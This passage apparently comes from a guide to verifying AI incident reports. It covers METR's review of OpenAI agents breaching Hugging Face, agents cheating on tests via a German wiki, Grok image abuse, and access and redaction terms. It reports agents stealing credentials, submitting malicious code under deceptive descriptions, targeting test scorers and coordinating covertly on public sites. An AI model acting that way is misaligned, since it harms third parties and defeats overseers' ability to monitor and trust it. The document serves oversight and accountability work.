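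The analysts also tended to take the agents' side. One described an agent that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking description, but didn't mention that this was deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express that the main problem was that the AI was "very credulous".

More worryingly, GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied in its analysis of the evidence, since it was one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators found no case of it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

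A model from another developer would be better. Running one with openly available weights on a computer in the building would keep the transcripts there. The investigators could also mix in some transcripts that people had already read closely, to measure how often the AI analysts got them wrong. Even with both precautions, a person would still need to read the passages on which the main conclusions depend.

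### What OpenAI let the investigators publish

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from their report. OpenAI received successive drafts and returned comments and redactions over about three weeks before publication on August 26.

OpenAI limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. Their private report to the company had contained more than 100. They paraphrased some of the others and marked each paraphrase with curly brackets, so readers can tell the agents' words from the investigators' interpretation. This convention is also useful for hazardous content, since an expert could describe a dangerous passage in general terms and mark where the original had been.

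The report begins with a redaction statement that the two sides had agreed to allow. According to this statement, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." Without such a statement, readers couldn't tell a complete account from one with its most damaging parts removed. But it covers only what the investigators saw and OpenAI then cut from their text, not material that OpenAI never showed the investigators.

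Even a disclosed redaction can prevent readers from checking a result. For example, the investigators first calculated that system resets had erased 7.5% of the agents' activity on the board. They considered this too high and settled on 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers have to trust the investigators' judgement.

Cotra later explained the principle behind the report in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argues that outsiders will generally have to trust investigators not to lie, but should be able to judge the evidence for themselves as far as possible. That also makes it easier to spot an evaluator who is too friendly to the company. She concedes that the Hugging Face report fell short in some respects because it described its methods but omitted the computer code and the instructions given to the AI analysts.

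### The dispute over dates and scope

OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13, although almost all the transcripts came from the last week. According to OpenAI, a model first gained administrator access to the package store on June 26, and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on July 13. The investigators saw the agents lose access to Hugging Face on July 13, which supports that end date for an investigation limited to that attack.

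The agents continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that this was probably more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether OpenAI was fixing the problem. He said the investigation had covered "only a small part" of what happened. His criticism carries more weight because his own chief scientist was one of the three investigators.

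METR doesn't claim to have covered the later events. It replies that OpenAI was forthcoming, brought in outsiders during its own investigation, and invited them back when the data proved inadequate. METR hopes other developers will follow this precedent. OpenAI also called the collaboration an important precedent and said it would improve its support for future investigations.

METR also admits to a conflict of interest. It relies on good relationships with AI companies and worried that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting investigators. This affected how it drafted and redacted the report, though it stands by its conclusions.

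The investigators' answers to the seven questions are credible within their limits. However, the restriction on dates is a more serious limitation than it first appears, because the excluded week includes the period when agents might have altered the message board. A verifier can't properly assess whether records are authentic without examining what happened to them up to when they were copied.

### METR's proposal and the comparison with air accidents

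METR had already proposed a more thorough kind of investigation in late July. Developers would keep track of incidents, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| Access that METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
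| Read complete transcripts, or use the original test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small parts missing |
| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar incidents | None |

The missing access is largely what an investigator would need to answer the questions that OpenAI ruled out. They have to run the model to find out whether an agent would have done something worse, and look at its training to find out why it behaved as it did. METR would also like researchers to retrain models with parts of the training data removed, to see whether the behaviour disappears. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and that a narrower one can establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face investigation is best judged as one of these narrower investigations.

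Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, thinks AI companies could give outsiders much more access. She told The Indian Express that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, even though the makers of those systems also have intellectual property to protect.

An AI investigator could have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can enter the site of a crash, inspect company records and issue subpoenas. Airlines and manufacturers help establish the facts, but the board decides the probable cause and writes the report. US law bars the board from releasing cockpit audio, but it publishes the parts of the written transcript that it considers relevant to the accident. An AI investigator could similarly read everything and publish only what is necessary.

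The comparison is limited because most air accidents leave wreckage that the manufacturer doesn't control, whereas an AI developer may hold nearly all the evidence. Legal powers of access are therefore more important for AI incidents, since an investigator who needs the developer's permission has few other ways to get evidence if the developer refuses.

### Access terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

Publication terms have varied widely, even between the same organizations. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. The terms were different for a separate embedded review, in which one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research worked inside OpenAI from July 21 to August 11. They published a summary in October.

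The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site, and the devices they used had to stay there. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

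Anthropic announced broader terms on October 15. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment staff. Anthropic can't veto their findings, including those about incidents. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

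| Term | Hugging Face investigation | Pilot review at OpenAI | METR team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside staff | Three | Two | Six |
| Access | Data on request; nine researchers | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment staff |
| Main exclusions | The main model; events after July 13 | Not stated in the press account | Customer data, privileged legal material, model architecture |
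| Public report | Detailed, with redactions | Broad summary, with redactions | No prior approval; narrow redactions |
| Can outsiders disclose redactions? | Yes | Not independently | Yes, and they can dispute them |

When a chatbot gives a member of the public a hazardous answer, the transcript is customer data. The exclusion of customer data might therefore prevent the METR team at Anthropic from reading it, even though the team has access to far more of the company. The transcripts in the Hugging Face case were different because agents produced them during OpenAI's own tests. An agreement meant to cover ordinary chatbot incidents should let the verifier see a disputed conversation with the user's consent or under a legal order.

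Organizations that the company already knows can also get these terms more easily. Anthropic has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that, as late as October 5, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Having company employees watch the evaluators at work was also under discussion. This might prevent leaks, but staff would probably speak less freely in interviews with a colleague in the room. METR has asked for private interviews.

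No on-site investigation of another AI incident seems to have been published since October. The closest is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the assessment drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on staff interviews.

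METR's longer access did not give readers more evidence to examine, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions, and it included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others develop AI faster.

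### Terms to settle before the first visit

A verifier should try to get the following terms in writing, preferably before an incident happens:

- **Dates.** The verifier can extend the period if the evidence leads outside it, and can always examine what happened to the records until somebody copied them.
- **Preservation.** The developer copies all potentially relevant records at once to a system that the agents can't reach. It keeps an encrypted copy of every model involved.
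- **Selection.** The verifier writes the rule for choosing transcripts and watches the developer run it.
- **Completeness.** The verifier draws a random sample from a separate record of events, if possible one held by another organization, and publishes the result.
- **Digests.** The verifier leaves with a digest of each set of files, for checking anything the developer produces later.
- **Models.** The verifier can run the models involved in a secure setting, or can state publicly that the developer refused.
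- **Analysis.** The developer provides enough computing power and allows AI tools from other companies on the premises. People check a sample of the AI's work.
- **Interviews.** Staff can speak to the verifier without a manager or company observer present.
- **Return visits.** The verifier can come back when new data arrives or an important question remains open.
- **Hazardous and private content.** The verifier can read it where the law allows, but publishes only a general description and marks what is missing.
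- **Redactions.** The developer can remove only agreed categories of information, by a fixed deadline. The verifier can say how much the developer removed and whether it affected the conclusions.
- **Publication.** The developer can correct factual errors but can't veto or indefinitely delay the report.
- **Money and future access.** The report discloses any payment, free credits or continuing relationship. The developer can't withdraw access already promised because it dislikes the findings.

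## Checking the report against records the developer does not hold

When an AI agent acts on outside systems, the owners of those systems usually have some record of it. The developer can refuse access to its offices or hand over incomplete files, but it can't rewrite the logs on another company's servers. A verifier can often use these records to confirm that an incident happened, and when, without reading anything harmful.

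A web server typically logs the time of each request, the network address it came from, what the visitor asked for, and whether the request succeeded. Package registries, which distribute reusable software, record who uploaded each package and when, and usually publish its digest. Wikis and forums show the time and account name beside each post.

Stolen credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, are especially useful because both the victim and the intruder may have a record of them. Two companies can compare digests of a token to check whether they have found the same one. The digests don't need a salt if the token is long and random.

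### Hugging Face published first

In *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's production systems. Hugging Face did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to its own models five days later, so Hugging Face couldn't have adjusted its first account to match OpenAI's.

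The attacker had entered through a malicious dataset, stolen credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. Commercial models refused to process the attack commands, a problem METR's investigators also had, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines. This also kept the attack code and stolen credentials inside the company.

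The credentials linked the intrusion to OpenAI. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, summarizes a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found while investigating its own agents. Hugging Face had already revoked them because the intruder had used them. The two companies found the same credentials in different records, which is much stronger evidence of a link than a similar date or method of attack.

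On July 27, Hugging Face published a timeline of about 17,600 actions by the agent between 02:28 UTC on July 9 and 14:14 UTC on July 13, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face recovered the actions from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, a separate environment for running programs. It said the agent spent roughly two and a half days inside Hugging Face's own systems. Counting back from the last action puts the entry early on July 11. METR, working from OpenAI's transcripts, also dated the start of the attack to July 11.

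This agreement is reassuring, but the two accounts are not fully independent. The companies were working together by then, and Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. The table separates what each company could establish from its own records.

| Claim | Hugging Face's evidence | Evidence from OpenAI | Independently confirmed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents broke into Hugging Face | Its July 16 disclosure | Its own investigation and attribution | Yes |
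| The agents stole credentials | It had revoked them after the attack | It found them and asked for their revocation | Yes |
| The intrusion lasted from about July 11 to July 13 | Its detailed timeline | Transcripts that METR examined | Largely, though OpenAI contributed to the timeline |
| Many agents took part | Activity across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes | About 700 agents in the transcripts and messages | The swarm, but not the number |
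| An unreleased research model was mainly responsible | None in the first disclosure | OpenAI's own account | No |

OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face production servers and gained full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face can check the number of servers against its own records, so OpenAI would risk a public contradiction by understating it.

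Motive is harder to establish from outside. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's belief that the agent was trying to cheat on a test and had inferred that the company might host the test's reference solutions. METR found from the agents' reasoning text that the agents were more interested in the scorer than in the answers. Hugging Face was right about the cheating, but it could not reliably tell from its logs exactly what the agents were looking for.

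A victim's account can also change. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) describes later corrections to the length of the attack, the datasets affected and the role of third parties. These corrections are a good sign, since Hugging Face was updating its account as it learned more. A verifier should still save a copy and a digest of every version, to be able to tell what the victim knew before speaking to the developer.

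Other companies' records can confirm smaller parts of an incident report. OpenAI said its agents had exploited flaws in Artifactory, a package store made by the software company JFrog. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes credit OpenAI with finding eight vulnerabilities. The notes confirm that the flaws existed, but not that the agents used them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. Such a check is useful, but a verifier should give more weight to a record that OpenAI neither commissioned nor controlled.

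### The German wiki

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed and announced the attack. Outsiders discovered another incident that neither the developer nor the affected site had announced.

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on September 4, 2026. Willison (2026) describes their method in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. After the Hugging Face attack, they wondered whether agents had left traces elsewhere on the internet. They asked an AI model to list kinds of website that agents might be able to write to. The list included early wikis, and they then searched the sites it covered.

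They found that agents had used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming site, to exchange answers and advice on cheating in tests. The edit history gave them a timeline:

- May 24: agents begin posting on DseWiki.
- June 2: a human moderator notices and removes what looks like spam.
- June 16: activity surges, with about 13,000 edits over the following week.
- June 22: the edits stop.
- July 1–2: agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic.

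#### How the researchers identified OpenAI

The researchers had no access to OpenAI's systems, so they inferred the source from several clues. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that roughly half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. This is weak evidence by itself because anyone can choose such a name.

Network addresses are better evidence. They are hard to fake in an exchange with a website, because the site sends its replies to the address it was given. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026) reports that addresses and other technical details also pointed to OpenAI. But an address identifies a network, not a person or a model. Unrelated customers of a cloud company may share addresses, and an intruder can route traffic through somebody else's computer.

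Visitors from addresses associated with OpenAI looked at the wiki in June, and the agents' activity then fell sharply. The researchers concluded, partly from this timing, that OpenAI employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. A coincidence is possible, but a prankster would have had to make thousands of edits, produce matching network traces and stop at the right moment. The combined evidence was strong before OpenAI commented.

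#### What OpenAI confirmed

On September 5, OpenAI confirmed that the agents in the wiki incident were its own. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the full statement, which refers to the incident as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites." OpenAI said it had regarded the incident as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and promised a framework for reporting such events.

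The statement left out when OpenAI learned of the incident, how many edits its agents had made, and which model they ran on. Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, but that denial doesn't address when officials knew. The European Commission told reporters that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met the EU deadline.

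Public evidence was particularly valuable here because asking OpenAI directly had not produced answers. According to Nolan, US Representative Pat Ryan said that he and a colleague had asked the company about similar cases after the Hugging Face attack, and that it had refused to answer.

The researchers also published their data, which Willison converted into a searchable database. Press accounts gave figures of 15,000 edits and 18,000 posts, which anyone can check against the data. Publishing it was reasonable because the material was already public and consisted mostly of links and test answers. Some messages, however, described ways around network controls, so a safer release would have given the times, account names and digests of those messages without their text.

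#### Copies and imitations

Volunteers soon went looking for similar sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported on September 10 that they had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and the volunteers couldn't link most of the new sites to a company.

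Verifiers should be more cautious about posts found after the first report of an incident, because pranksters can imitate what it described. A post that the server recorded before that report is much better evidence than one that appeared the week after. The site's owner can help by supplying the server log, since a writer can put any date in the text of a post.

Repeated reports can also make an incident seem better confirmed than it is. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs an incident monitor that contains two machine-written entries about the wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024, but the edits were from 2026. Neither entry is a separate observation of the event, so neither helps a verifier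 confirm it.

### Copy the logs before cleaning up

The owners of affected systems have good reasons to remove what an intruder left behind. DseWiki's moderator deleted the agents' pages. Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised computers. OpenAI deleted messages from its package store after an outage on July 4, more than two weeks before it understood what its agents had been doing.

Each of these steps can destroy evidence, so the owner should first copy and hash the logs and affected files, and note any clock errors. A server running five minutes fast can make a response appear to precede the request that caused it. The owner can then delete malicious or private material from the live system.

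### Estimating an incident from a sample

Some incidents involve too many outputs to check one by one. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn photographs of people into sexualized images. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so researchers could study them without xAI's records.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days from December 29. It classified about 65% of the sample as sexualized and estimated that Grok posted about 3 million such images in total. It also estimated that about 23,000 of the 4.6 million were sexualized images that appeared to show children, which corresponds to roughly 100 images in the sample.

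Each sampled image represents 230 others (4,600,000 ÷ 20,000). If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* images has some property, an approximate 95% interval for the true share is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

The estimate for sexualized images is 65% ± 0.66 percentage points, or about 2.96 to 3.02 million images. For those that appeared to show children, it is 0.5% ± 0.1 percentage points, or about 18,500 to 27,500. The second interval is wider relative to its estimate because it is based on only about 100 images.

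These intervals cover only random sampling error. CCDH classified the images with AI software, which could also make mistakes. If it missed 5% of sexualized images and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, a measured share of 65% would imply a true share of 66.7%, or about 3.07 million images. That correction of more than 75,000 images is larger than the sampling margin of 30,000. Mistakes matter even more for rare images, because wrongly flagging just 0.1% of the sample would add 20 images to a count of about 100.

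The total also depends on the definition of a sexualized image. CCDH included people in underwear or swimwear. It didn't examine the prompts, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from wholly invented images, and its total is therefore not a count of victims. The New York Times used a more conservative approach and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images posted over nine days, or about 41%, were sexualized images of women.

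AI Forensics, a European non-profit, examined 20,000 Grok images from December 25 to January 1. It found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. If the images were a random sample, the margin of error on the 53% would be about 0.7 percentage points, so chance couldn't explain the gap with CCDH's 65%. The two groups covered different dates and used different definitions. The 2% and CCDH's 0.5% aren't directly comparable either, because a picture of a young person isn't necessarily sexualized.

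All three estimates cover only public posts, so they exclude whatever users generated privately. They are also too low if X removed the worst images before researchers collected them. They don't measure how many requests Grok refused, which would require a refusal log.

#### Handling the illegal images

Sampling limits how many images anyone has to look at, but any illegal images in the sample are still unlawful to keep. Researchers can report the link without saving the file. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher at AI Forensics, told Wired that he had separately reviewed about 800 archived links from Grok's own image service and reported around 70 to European regulators as possible sexualized content involving minors.

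The Internet Watch Foundation said it had found criminal images of girls aged 11 to 13 that appeared to have been made with Grok. Users of a dark-web forum claimed to have used the tool. The foundation could confirm what the images showed, but the users' claim alone is weak evidence of which model made them.

In a future study, it would be safest for software to select the sample and send suspected abuse images straight to an authorized body, which would tell the researchers only how many it confirmed. The researchers could publish the sampling rule and salted commitments to the list of post identifiers. The same body could then repeat the count later without anyone publishing a directory of illegal images.

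### An espionage report with few technical details

In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to target roughly 30 organizations and had succeeded in a small number of cases, and that the AI had performed 80% to 90% of the work.

Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticized Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise. These are traces such as network addresses, domain names and file digests that other organizations can look for in their own logs. Without them or the names of any victims, outsiders could not search for the same attackers or test the claim about how much the AI had done.

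Anthropic said in its report that it had notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities, so some people outside the company could check parts of the account privately. It also said the attackers had relied mostly on common open-source tools. Digests of those tools would have been of limited use, since they would also match copies that security staff use legitimately. But this doesn't explain why the report has no network addresses or more detailed timeline.

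The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. The two rates differ by a factor of several hundred or more. Anthropic deserves credit for the correction, but readers had no data that would have let them find the error.

Developers have sound reasons to withhold some indicators, such as protecting victims or an active investigation. Anthropic could still have given them to an independent security body and published that body's name, the number of affected organizations that had confirmed the activity in their own logs, and a digest of the withheld file.

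### Amazon's reports to the clearinghouse

A report can concern genuine material and still be almost useless to its recipients. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC, the US clearinghouse, had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, up from 67,000 in 2024. The vast majority came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material in data it was collecting to train AI models.

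NCMEC said Amazon's reports were not actionable because they omitted where the material came from. Investigators can't learn from a digest match which site hosted an image or who shared it.

Amazon replied that the data came from third parties and that it didn't have the details needed for an actionable report. It said it had told NCMEC this when it set up the reporting channel in 2024, and had kept the channel separate so that these reports would not interfere with other reports. It also said that it deliberately used a broad matching threshold, which produced many false positives. The number of reports therefore doesn't show how many abuse images there were, although over-reporting is easier to defend than ignoring possible matches.

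If a company records the source link and download time when it collects a file, before any scan, it can still report both after destroying the image. It should treat links to suspected abuse material as sensitive and send them only to the clearinghouse or police. If it buys data from a supplier, the contract can require the supplier to keep the same information. Stanford's LAION-5B study was much easier to act on because the dataset consisted of links.

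### The minimum contents of a checkable report

A report should give outsiders enough detail to search for evidence and ask the right organization for it, but it doesn't need to reproduce the harmful content.

| Item | What to state | How it helps a verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Times | Start, end, detection and reporting times in UTC, each marked exact or estimated | Another organization can search the right part of its logs |
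| Model version | The exact version and safeguards in use, or that these are unknown | The verifier can request matching records and test the right model |
| Affected parties | Their names, or their number and type if names must stay private, and whether they have been told | The verifier can seek confirmation from them |
| Indicators | Relevant network addresses, account names, package names and digests of stolen credentials | Other organizations can check whether the same thing happened to them |
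| Digest | A digest of the preserved evidence, salted where somebody could guess the content, with a trusted timestamp | The verifier can detect later changes |
| Holder of the evidence | The organization, a contact, the release conditions and the planned deletion date | The verifier knows whom to ask and how soon |
| Destroyed material | What somebody destroyed, when, why and on whose authority | The verifier can distinguish a declared gap from an unexplained one |

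The developer can put sensitive details, such as victims' names, in a confidential annex for the regulator and publish a salted commitment to it.

Some entries may be unknown at first. Hugging Face said in its July 16 disclosure that it hadn't identified the model and was still assessing whether the attack had affected customer data. That was more useful than a confident guess, and readers knew where to expect updates. When a developer fills such gaps, it should keep the original version available and give the date and reason for each change.

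A report about one hazardous chatbot answer will often have no outside indicators to list. When it has none, the developer should say so and take particular care over the digest and the holder of the evidence.
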